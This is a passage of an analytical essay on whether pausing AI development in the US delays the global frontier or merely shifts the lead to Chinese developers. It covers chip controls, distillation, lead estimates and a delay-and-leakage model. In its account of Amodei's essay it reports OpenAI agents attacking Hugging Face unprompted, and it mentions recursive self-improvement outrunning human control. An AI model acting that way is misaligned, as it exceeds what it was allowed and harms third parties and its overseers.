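# Whether Brakes on AI Delay the Global Frontier or Only Change Who Leads

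## The claim that slowing AI in one place only moves it elsewhere

The displacement objection to slowing artificial intelligence (AI) is that development would move to other firms or countries, so the most capable systems would arrive just as soon under a different owner. American politicians and commentators made versions of this objection in September 2026, after the head of a leading AI company asked his own industry to slow down. People who fear AI can also hold this view, and conclude that a slowdown would give no extra time to make AI safer.

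The global frontier is the most capable AI system in the world at a given time, released or not. The developer or country that has that system is the leader, and the others are followers. A brake is any measure that slows AI development by some of them, such as a law, a voluntary pause, a cap on computing power, or a ban on selling chips to a rival.

### What developers build, with what, and where

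A frontier model is one at or near the global frontier. Developers train it by running enormous quantities of data through a network and adjusting the network's numerical parameters, called weights, to improve its outputs. The best current models can also act as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer, such as writing software, with little supervision.

Training, testing and running such models all take compute, the processing power of specialised chips. Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, called compute "the most important ingredient" of frontier development in a May 2026 paper on the US and China. Governments can restrict access to chips, and since October 2022 the US and its allies have used export controls to limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. The controls have gaps, including chip smuggling in Southeast Asia and Chinese firms renting American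 chips remotely from data centres there, according to a syndicated report on NDTV. President Trump has kept the controls on the most advanced chips but has been open to selling China others, such as Nvidia's H200. Beijing has avoided the H200 to develop its own chip industry.

Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another. A company may use its own large model to teach a smaller, cheaper one. American developers and officials object when a competitor does it without permission. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports Anthropic's allegation that Chinese laboratories open thousands of fake accounts to collect the answers of American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* prefers a broader term for benefiting from a leader's work, "drafting", from cycling, where a rider behind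 another meets less wind. Besides distilling the leader's models, a follower can read its research, adopt efficiency gains it has already proven, or steal its secrets.

Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Closed models stay on the developer's servers, and customers can use them only through an app or a paid connection. The difference matters for any brake because a developer can withdraw a closed model but cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that other people have already downloaded.

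The newsletter writer Alberto judges in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch them. Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI are their best-known American competitors. The main Chinese developers include Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind the best American ones, though published estimates of the gap vary a good deal. The hardware gap is much larger, with the US having about nine times China's AI compute, according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026).

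### How the claim was made in 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set off the September argument with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could outrun people's ability to control the results. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, without being asked to. Amodei proposed that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, with outside evaluators to confirm it. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time well. His plan had three steps: evaluators embedded in each company, which Anthropic promised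 to accept unilaterally; limits agreed among companies in democracies; and as much coordination with authoritarian governments as possible.

Amodei also set a limit on his own proposal, which is a form of the displacement claim. In a passage reported in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he wrote that companies in democracies can slow down only by the amount of the lead that American firms hold over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. A Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", he wrote, because those projects would run the risks that American firms were avoiding and, even if nothing went wrong, could give China military dominance. Amodei also wants to widen the American lead, which would leave more room to slow down. He asks for tighter limits on chips and chipmaking equipment,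 action against smuggling and remote access, and better protection against the theft of weights. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he believes these measures could widen the lead over three to five years.

The day after the essay appeared, Trump told CBS News that the US was leading China and that he wanted "to keep it that way because who wins AI wins" (quoted in TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). He also argued that the dangers were exaggerated, and MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported his complaint that "negative forces" were behind the warnings. Only the remark about winning bears on displacement, because if the dangers are imaginary, a brake is pointless wherever the work goes.

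Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, made the claim most plainly. "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," he said on CNN the same day. He did not object to companies choosing to slow down, but he opposed a moratorium imposed by Congress. The displacement argument does little to justify that distinction. A follower gains on a leader that slows voluntarily just as it gains on one that Congress has stopped, unless the voluntary slowdown is shorter or easier to abandon when a rival comes close.

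The reply by David Sacks, the investor whom Trump had made his AI adviser in 2025, seems to have relied on different arguments. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* (2026), a podcast discussion of that week, introduces the dispute with him as one about whether product liability is already enough and how much an eighteen-month pause would hold back cancer cures and software projects. Both arguments apply even if a pause would work perfectly. The second fails if pauses delay nothing, because a pause that leaves the worldwide date unchanged doesn't postpone anyone's cancer cure by eighteen months, though it may change who sells it. A critic who argues both that a pause would delay cures and that it would only move AI development elsewhere has to say which kind of pause he has in mind.

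In a press article, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) added open weights to the argument. He sees two ways to win: reaching superintelligence first, or owning the open model that everyone else builds on. He thinks China already leads in open models, and that requiring inspections and recallable releases would shut American developers out of that contest while Chinese developers continued.

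### The argument in premises

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Some follower is able to carry the frontier forward without the present leader.
2. That follower would be willing to do so.
3. Withholding advanced chips does not stop it.
4. Openly released weights keep capability spreading, whatever the leader does.
5. The firms under a brake, their staff and their compute can move to a place where the brake does not apply.

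Therefore a brake in one place does not change the worldwide date on which a given capability arrives.

The statements of September 2026 are much shorter than this. Johnson takes the follower's ability and willingness for granted, and he makes a claim about who will be ahead without giving a date. Most of the political statements do the same. A reader can accept that China would overtake America if America stopped, and still ask when China would reach the capabilities that America had been about to reach.

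The premises also describe three different routes by which AI development could move elsewhere. The first requires a follower that has the ability, the willingness and the access to chips to continue the work. The second is open weights, which give the leader's or a follower's results to people who could not have produced them. The third is relocation, which needs no follower because the present leader carries on under another jurisdiction.

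Who counts as a follower depends on whom the brake binds. If Anthropic slowed down alone, the nearest follower would be OpenAI, working under the same laws and buying the same chips, and displacement would look almost certain. If every American company slowed down, the follower would probably be Chinese. A treaty that bound both countries would leave only cheats and small developers. People who campaign for a pause therefore complain that the objection doesn't address their proposal. In Astral Codex Ten's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the opponent hears only the word "unilateral" while the supporter quotes Pause AI asking for a treaty that China would also have to sign. Against a treaty, the objection becomes a doubt about whether China would sign and comply.

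### Brakes on oneself and brakes on a rival

Pacing, domestic regulation and a moratorium by Congress slow the country that adopts them, while export controls slow other countries. If the leader continues at full speed, controls that slow only the follower lengthen the lead without changing when the world reaches a given level of AI capability. They begin to affect that date when the leader slows too, because they determine how far it can slow before being overtaken.

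Amodei proposes precautions at home together with chip controls. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out his principles for American legislation. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei's answer on China is that the US has other means of restraining it and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. As part of that restraint, he supports three bills on chips and chipmaking tools. The combination makes sense only if chip controls work. Trump cites China in rejecting a slowdown, but he also keeps controls on the best chips. Those controls would need some other justification if they did nothing to hold back Chinese AI.

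A brake can also act on either development or release, and ChinaTalk's article on Chinese AI considers each. In one scenario, the government limits companies' inputs, such as compute or the use of AI to automate AI research. In the other, companies keep building but test each new model for longer before releasing it. Holding models back does not slow the growth of capability inside the company, so it does not delay the global frontier as defined here. It may slow the followers, though, because they have to wait longer for new models to learn from. ChinaTalk's illustration supposes that drafting is worth about six months to Chinese developers. Six more months of secrecy would then set them back by roughly as much as it delays American companies' public releases, and the true gap might hardly change.

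A company that withholds a model from customers can still use it to build the next one, which matters for the risk that worries Amodei most. Mowshowitz lists five principles from Amodei's second essay. Three of them, on risk assessment, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, may delay a release or a training run, depending on what the evaluators find. The other two, pacing and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, are aimed at development.

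### What a defender of each premise has to show

Keeping up with the leader is weaker evidence than it seems that a follower could advance the frontier itself. Defenders of the claim have to show that the follower could make the next advances with nobody ahead to copy, and that it has the chips, money and researchers to do so at scale. National compute totals are not enough to show this, because a large training run uses what one developer can gather in one place. Parrack raises this objection himself, asking what happens if China pools its compute and the US cannot.

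Rivalry alone would not make a follower willing to advance the frontier. Its government or investors would have to pay for frontier development with no leader left to chase, and prefer that to spending the money on deploying existing AI. They would also have to turn down any offer of mutual restraint. Hostile comments about a foreign proposal, such as the Global Times' charge that Amodei's plan was meant to curb China's AI, show distrust of the proposal but are weaker evidence of what Beijing would do if American companies slowed down.

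The two sides disagree about chips. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points out that the estimated gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its controls. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Both could be right about their facts. A defender of the premise has to compare the gap with what it would have been without controls, and then show that the follower has enough smuggled, rented or domestically made chips to take the lead, not just to follow.

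Open-weight models spread widely. Leavy cites three billion downloads of Qwen in six months. But copying an existing model does not advance the global frontier. The spread of open models supports the claim that a slowdown just moves AI progress elsewhere only if open developers would keep producing new capabilities after the closed leaders slowed, or if outsiders could build on the released weights until they passed the point where the leaders had stopped.

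For a brake to push AI development elsewhere, the work itself has to move. A company that registers its headquarters abroad but keeps its engineers and data centres where they are has moved very little, and a brake might still reach it. Moving the work requires researchers willing to go, a host country with spare power and chips, and a move quick enough to matter. Remote rental shows that researchers need not live near their chips, but not that a frontier developer could take its whole operation out of American reach, particularly when American export rules govern many of the chips it would want.

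Finally, a brake can delay the frontier even if it changes who leads. Bauschard's question of what a country is supposed to lead in applies here too, because one developer may be ahead in cyberattack and behind in robotics, and each capability arrives on its own date. Suppose the leader would reach one capability in January 2028 and the follower in July. If the leader slows by four months, the capability arrives in May and the leader still reaches it first. If the leader stops altogether and the follower keeps its old pace, the follower reaches it in July, six months later than the leader would have. Johnson would be right that China had gone past, but the brake would still have delayed the frontier. For the date to stay in January, the follower would have to make up the six months, or the leader's work would have to continue elsewhere without interruption. If the follower had been depending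 on the leader, the capability may arrive after July.

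## How to measure delay and displacement

A six-month gap between leader and follower, like the one in that example, can mean several things, which lead to different answers about what a brake would do. Suppose a Chinese developer releases a model in July that matches the best American model from February of that year. The newsletter writer scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls those five months the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is how long the Chinese developer will take, starting in July, to match the best American model of July. "Lead" normally means the backward-looking gap, because anyone can calculate it from models that already exist. The forward-looking gap is a forecast that depends on assumptions about chips, talent and how much AI helps its own developers. The two gaps are equal only if the Chinese developer takes as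 long to get from the February level to the July level as the American developers did.

Neither number measures how long a follower would take to catch up if the leader stopped. The follower learns from the leader's new models, and a halt would end that supply. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore argue, in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, that people should ask what the gap would look like if the US slowed down. The forecasting group AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier*, puts the American lead at about four to eight months but estimates that China would take approximately a year to catch up after an American halt, because much of its progress comes from American models and algorithms. This catch-up time matters more for a brake than the lead does.

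The lead also depends on which models one counts. The public lead compares released models, while the internal lead includes those that only a company's staff can use. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but scaling01 notes that employees had access to a version from 24 February, six weeks earlier. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the public lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The global frontier includes unreleased models, so the internal lead is the right one for judging a brake, but outsiders can only guess at it. OpenAI provided a partial remedy in late 2026 when, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, it published the perplexity of its base models over time, which measures how well they predict text before any further training, and suggested using it as a measure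 for pacing.

### How the main index works

Much of the argument about the US and China relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research institute Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, or standard tests of AI models. Epoch combines the scores using item response theory, which assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends on the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. A plain average would count an easy test as heavily as a hard one, and few models have taken every test.

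scaling01 explains the procedure. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50% on it, and a slope, which shows how sharply scores rise as capability rises. The calculation then finds the capability score for each model that best predicts all the results it has. Anthropic has its own version of the index, in which GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, has a difficulty slightly below 130. Claude 3 Opus has a score that predicts a result just under 50%, and it actually got 50.4%. On Epoch's scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, stands at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

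By this measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and the gap has stayed between four and 14 months.

The average lag is more reliable than any single measurement. Epoch scores DeepSeek's V3.2 at 144.6, with a confidence interval from 141.0 to 147.2. scaling01 estimates that OpenAI gains about 14 points a year, so that interval spans roughly five months of progress. The choice of release date adds more uncertainty. Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning model scored 145.3 in July 2025, slightly below OpenAI's o3 at 146.8. Epoch's table has two dates for o3, because OpenAI announced it in December 2024 and released it the following April. Qwen3 was therefore seven months behind o3 counting from the announcement, or a little over three counting from the release.

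### Readings from 2026

The widest disagreement was over Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026. It beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, responded with a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* He thinks the model has overturned the usual estimate that China is six to eight months behind the U.S.

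scaling01 measured a gap of only 1.2 to 1.6 months on the index published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But tests of agents and short coding problems make up 58% of that index, and Kimi K3 is strongest at coding. Its provisional ECI score of 155.5 fell between those of two OpenAI models, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. A line fitted through several years of releases gave a gap of six months. Kimi K3 also still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

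Other estimates from 2026 are closer to the older average. NDTV reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute found leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind closed frontier models, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. Late in the year, 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* found that the best Chinese models matched American scores from six and a half months earlier. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that the gap could grow to nine months. Five to seven months seems a fair summary of the public lead, though an index weighted towards coding will make it look smaller.

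Some reports give the gap in other units. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent of performance, the lowest on record. Converting this to months requires knowing how long the leaders took to gain their last 3 percent. ECI points are also hard to convert, though less so. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models of any country have trailed closed ones by an average of four months and eight points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. At OpenAI's recent rate, eight points is nearly seven months of progress. At the 25 points a year that scaling01 calculates for Anthropic, counting an estimated score for Mythos Preview, eight points is less than four months.

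Forecasts of China's lag are longer than backward-looking estimates. Extending the trend for China as a whole, scaling01 estimated that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. The separate trends for Moonshot and Zhipu, the Chinese developers improving fastest, pointed to late December 2026, almost nine months after the announcement. 80,000 Hours advises its audience to expect whatever worries them about today's best American AI from China "about six months later". That treats the backward-looking gap as a forecast, and on scaling01's figures it is several months too short.

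### When a brake causes delay and a change of leader

We can measure delay and displacement on the same scale by expressing progress in months at the leader's normal pace. A capability is K months ahead if the leader would reach it in K months with nothing to slow it. If the leader halts today for d months and then resumes its normal pace, it reaches that capability after K + d months.

The follower needs C months, its catch-up time, to get to the level where the leader stopped. From there it has nobody to follow. It moves at pace g, where 1 is the leader's normal pace, and covers the remaining distance in K/g months, so it arrives after C + K/g months. The world gets the capability from whoever arrives first. Without the brake it would have had it after K months, and subtracting K from both arrival times gives:

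delay = the smaller of d and C + K(1/g − 1)

leakage rate = 1 − delay/d

The leakage rate, a term borrowed from climate policy, is the share of the intended delay that activity elsewhere cancels. At 0% the brake delays the frontier by the full intended amount, and at 100% it causes no delay.

The formula assumes that g is at most 1, so a follower alone would not advance faster than the present leader does. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives some reason for this assumption. It lists three ways for developers with little compute to get more out of their compute: inventing better algorithms and improving data faster than richer rivals, replicating the rivals' innovations, and training on the output of the rivals' models. Only the first gives them a chance of overtaking. In the formula's terms, copying shortens C but does little for g.

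The table uses the AI Futures Project's estimate for China, C = 12. All times are in months.

| Length of halt (d) | Follower's pace alone (g) | Distance to target (K) | Delay | Leakage rate | Who arrives first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | any up to 1 | any | 6 | 0% | Leader |
| 24 | 1 | any | 12 | 50% | Follower |
| 24 | 0.5 | 4 | 16 | 33% | Follower |
| 24 | 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 0% | Both together |
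| 120 | 1 | any | 12 | 90% | Follower |

The 6-month halt leaks nothing because the leader resumes work before the follower catches up. If the leader halts for 24 months and the follower works at full pace, the follower reaches every later capability a year before the leader, but a year later than the leader would have without the halt. As in the January and July example, the brake both changes who leads and delays the frontier.

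The follower takes 12 months to catch up, then 24 months to cover the last 12 months of work at half pace, so it arrives after 36 months. The leader waits 24 months and works for 12, so it arrives in the same month. If the target is closer, the follower has less ground to cover at half pace, so it beats the leader by a wider margin and less of the leader's wait delays the frontier.

The ten-year halt shows how percentages can mislead. Its leakage rate of 90% sounds like failure, but it produces a 12-month delay, the same as the two-year halt. Because the leakage rate depends on how long a halt was meant to last, the delay in months is a better measure of how much time the world gains.

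One halt can also have different leakage rates for different capabilities. Suppose the leader halts for 18 months while the follower advances at half the leader's usual pace and passes the leader's old level after 12 months. When the leader resumes, the follower is ahead by three months of progress at the leader's pace, and the leader overtakes it six months later. The follower is first to reach capabilities up to six months beyond the leader's old level. The leader is first to reach everything after that, 18 months later than it would have without the halt.

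This analysis refines Amodei's rule that companies in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead. For a halt, the limit is C + K(1/g − 1), which is at least 12 months on the AI Futures Project's estimate. Using the average public lead of seven months would underestimate that limit by at least five months. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. It is hard to give one without naming a capability and a length of slowdown.

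In the extreme case, a follower might be unable to advance without a leader. The Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares China to a water-skier, who may at times go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. In that case g is zero, the follower never catches up, and every halt delays the frontier by its full length. mtslive, in *America First*, concludes that if Chinese progress really follows American progress, pacing American models alone might slow the whole world without a treaty. People who say both that China copies everything and that it would race ahead during a pause are assuming that g is both low and high.

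The estimates of the lead and the catch-up time also give a rough idea of g. If China would need 12 months to make the four to eight months of progress that separate it from the leader, it would be moving at one to two thirds of the leader's normal pace, even while copying still helps. To match that normal pace after catching up, it would have to speed up just as it lost the benefit of copying. More chips might make that possible, but g = 1 is a generous assumption for the follower.

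### Slowing down without stopping

Most pacing proposals would not halt development. The AI Futures Project suggests, for example, that the government could require companies to spend 70% of their compute on serving customers, 25% on safety research that they publish, and 5% on making models more capable. ChinaTalk points out that each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so giving up a large share of compute sets a developer back less than one might expect from the percentage.

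Suppose a brake holds the leader to half its normal pace, while a follower seven months behind moves at 0.8 of that normal pace. The gap shrinks by 0.3 months every month, so the follower catches up after about 23 months. By then the frontier has advanced by just under 12 months of normal progress, so the brake has delayed it by almost a year, with no leakage. The follower then takes the lead, and the frontier moves at 0.8 of the normal pace for as long as the follower can sustain that alone.

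If a capability is 24 months away at the leader's normal pace, the leader would need 48 months at half pace. The follower reaches it in about 39. The brake therefore delays the capability by about 15 months, instead of the 24 it would without the follower, a leakage rate of 39%.

The 23-month estimate depends heavily on the follower's pace. At a pace of 0.9, the follower would catch up in under 18 months, but at 0.6 it would need 70 months, or nearly six years. Below half pace, it would fall further behind. The follower might also slow down during the slowdown, because a slower leader gives it less to copy. A prediction of when China would overtake the United States can therefore be no more reliable than its estimate of how fast Chinese models would improve while American models improved at half speed.

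### What the formula leaves out

These examples hold the follower's speed fixed, but a brake could raise it by sending money and staff to the follower. There are reasons to expect little of this in China's case. According to ChinaTalk, the revenue that American companies lost would not necessarily go to Chinese ones. Qian cites research finding that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. She puts pay at Chinese companies at about an eighth of the American level, and judges that any loss of staff would be too small to matter during a period of pacing. But those researchers stayed while American companies were working at full speed, and a long halt would remove one of the attractions she lists, the chance to work at the frontier. If only one American company stopped, its engineers could join a rival in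 the same city.

Theft could shorten C drastically. The AI Futures Project warns that American companies cannot yet protect their systems against a determined state, so China might obtain a new capability right after they do. In that case, the lead at the moment of the halt would matter little. The group adds that if companies used a slowdown to improve their security, they might end up further ahead of China when the most dangerous capabilities arrived.

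Leaders can also copy followers. Chinese advances in efficiency already reach American developers, according to ChinaTalk. In the example with a 24-month halt and a follower at half pace, the follower is six months beyond the leader's old level when the leader resumes. If the leader could copy all of that progress immediately, perhaps because the weights were open, it would reach a target 12 months beyond its old level 30 months after the halt began, rather than 36. The follower would then have cut the delay from 24 months to 18, and raised the leakage rate from 0% to 25%, without reaching the target first.

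A leader can also make up part of its own delay. During a halt, its staff could prepare training data and find more efficient ways to run models, then use both as soon as the halt ended. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that unused compute could pile up under an international agreement and make progress very fast if the agreement collapsed. These effects make the delay from a six-month halt shorter than six months, but they don't count as leakage because they happen inside the country or company with the brake.

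The largest omission is that AI may speed up AI research. Months of the leader's normal pace are a good unit only while that pace is steady. According to scaling01, the length of software task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a person would need, doubles about every four months. At that rate, a leader eight months ahead can handle tasks four times as long as the follower can. If automated research cut the doubling time to two months, the leader could handle tasks 16 times as long with the same lead. A lead of a few months would then matter far more than it does now, as a safety margin or as a military advantage.

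Automated research could also break the assumption that g is at most 1. A follower whose own models could do AI research might advance faster than the old leader did before its halt, though it would still need chips to run them. Some brakes also get stronger as research becomes more automated. One option from the AI Futures Project would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. This would slow them little while AI contributes little to the work, and much more once AI does most of it, so no single value of d can describe the effect.

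### Brakes on a follower

Controls that slow only a follower do not change the date of the frontier. In the formula, d is zero if the leader does not halt, so the delay is zero for any C and g. David Sacks was talking about who leads when he said that the US was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that every month therefore counted. Export controls that extended a six-month lead to 12 months would help keep the US ahead.

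Once the leader halts, the formula gives the controls' effect. If they raised China's catch-up time from 12 months to 18, an American halt of 24 months would delay the frontier by 18 months even if China kept working at full pace, and the leakage rate would drop from 50% to 25%. The controls would make no difference to a six-month halt, because its leakage rate is already zero. Controls on a follower might still slow the leader indirectly, because it would have fewer Chinese ideas to borrow and its managers might feel able to take longer over each model with no rival close behind.

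## How much followers depend on the leader

The AI Futures Project puts China's catch-up time at about a year, which is longer than the American lead because some of a follower's progress depends on the leader's research, model outputs and demonstrations. If this dependence is small, followers will keep roughly to their old schedule while the leader waits, but if it is large, a brake on the leader will slow them too.

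tilmanr and Schaeffer divide what Chinese models can do into homegrown capabilities, which come from domestic compute, talent and data, and capabilities derived from the US. They count as US-derived smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers, and the help that Chinese developers get from using American models. An American slowdown would not by itself stop the smuggling. The other sources would shrink, though not immediately, because whatever American companies had already published or released would still be there to copy.

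### Learning from research and demonstrations

Published research lets a follower skip the experiments that failed. Epoch AI notes that experiments take most of the compute that AI developers pay for. One of its examples of copying is RoseTTAFold, a rival to AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team built RoseTTAFold within seven months of AlphaFold 2's release, knowing little more than the outline of the design. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and Epoch AI estimates that it took about half as much compute.

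Sometimes a follower needs only to know that an idea works. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was the first reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Several other developers had their own within months. By Epoch AI's estimate, one of these, DeepSeek's R1, took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train and o1 perhaps ten times as many, though the figure for o1 is little more than a guess. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. OpenAI had to find out which approach deserved the effort, but a developer that starts after such an announcement can put all its effort into that approach.

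A demonstration can even determine what a follower works on. According to an unnamed source in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, DeepSeek would probably be building self-driving cars by now if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT in 2022. The company had been looking at nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design, but its founder, Liang Wenfeng, bet on language models because of ChatGPT.

Epoch AI doubts that these spillovers could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Even a follower that understood a new method the day it was released would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader would gain ground in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could get all the results from elsewhere. Epoch AI acknowledges that economists who study innovation seem to think such spillovers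 matter a great deal. But the one estimate it cites, that a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when other firms with similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, looks too small to close a tenfold gap.

### Training on the leader's answers

Distillation has become more valuable as post-training has come to use a larger share of AI companies' compute. Developers first pre-train a model to predict text from the internet, then post-train it. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and is rewarded for successful attempts, a process that takes a great deal of compute. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute rose from about 5% in early 2024 to a projected 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share fell from 67% to 7%. A follower that trains on the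 finished model's answers gets some of the result without repeating all of the trial and error.

The clearest public evidence of how well this works comes from DeepSeek, which used R1 to teach several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models. Epoch AI collected the results. Active parameters are those a model uses to produce each piece of text. AIME is a mathematics contest for strong secondary-school students, and MATH is an easier set of contest problems.

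| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B after distillation | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B after distillation | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B after distillation | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B after distillation | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

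The smallest model has about a twenty-fifth of R1's active parameters and still solves most of the MATH problems. On AIME it gets fewer than a third right, and on GPQA, a multiple-choice test with four options, it does only somewhat better than guessing. The amount of compute that distillation saves therefore depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI finds that it reduces the compute needed by several times for GPQA and by a hundred times or more for MATH. The table doesn't include scores from before distillation, but the Hindustan Times reports that one small model went from 14.6% to 45.8% on a popular mathematics test after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model.

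The evidence is thinner for broad ability. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on distillation's contribution. Distilled models also tend to do worse on questions that need a lot of factual knowledge. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs severalfold, but probably less than tenfold. It considers this the most convincing explanation of how developers with little compute keep up, ahead of their own inventions and the ideas they copy.

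The quantities of data are plausible too. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples came to about four billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for only 150,000. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, estimated in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens in total.

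Later disclosures were larger. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from the Washington think tank SCSP, reports that Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators linked to Alibaba. In September, Anthropic said that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Alibaba accounted for more than 151 million of them, according to 80,000 Hours. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank IAPS, notes that OpenAI and Google also published evidence of Chinese campaigns in February.

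All these numbers come from the companies that made the accusations, and SCSP warns that nobody has verified them independently. The numbers also don't show how much the Chinese models improved. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the "core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' strategy, but message counts cannot establish that. Some of China's distillation has little to do with the frontier. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. They describe researchers and companies using American models to build small, cheap models, and Beijing encouraging the practice to spread AI through manufacturing.

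SCSP says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. It would have had little reason to switch so quickly if the previous model had been nearly as useful to copy from, so the switch is better evidence of dependence on the leader than any total for the amount copied.

### Staff, second-hand data and theft

Staff who change employer carry know-how that companies never publish. Qian names two prominent returnees from the US, Moonshot's chief executive Yang Zhilin and Tencent's chief AI scientist Yao Shunyu. But her retention figures show that most Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions stay there, and pay gives them a reason to. Epoch AI puts junior researchers' pay at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. Ideas also spread through gossip, including at San Francisco house parties, according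 to ChinaTalk. A company in the same city benefits from that gossip more than one in Hangzhou, so this kind of dependence probably matters most when one American company slows down and its neighbours don't.

Followers can also buy training materials at a lower price after the leaders have paid a premium for them. Reinforcement learning needs environments, which are simulated tasks with some way of scoring each attempt, and specialist vendors sell these along with expert-written data. ChinaTalk gives the hypothetical example of two identical companies, one of which waits a few months and buys the same environments and datasets for a tenth of the price. That company would get the same training results and have money left over. Qian reports that Chinese companies still buy specialised data and environments because China's own industry is at an early stage. If American companies cut their orders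 during a slowdown, vendors would presumably make fewer new environments, and followers would eventually have less to buy cheaply.

Theft could save more time than any of these, but it is the hardest to express as an average number of months, because one success could remove most of a lead overnight while years of failed attempts would not affect benchmark results. A developer that stole a model's weights would need only chips to run the model. It might struggle to build the next one, since it would not necessarily have the data and training methods that produced the first. The estimates of dependence in months therefore mostly concern distillation.

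### Turning compute into months

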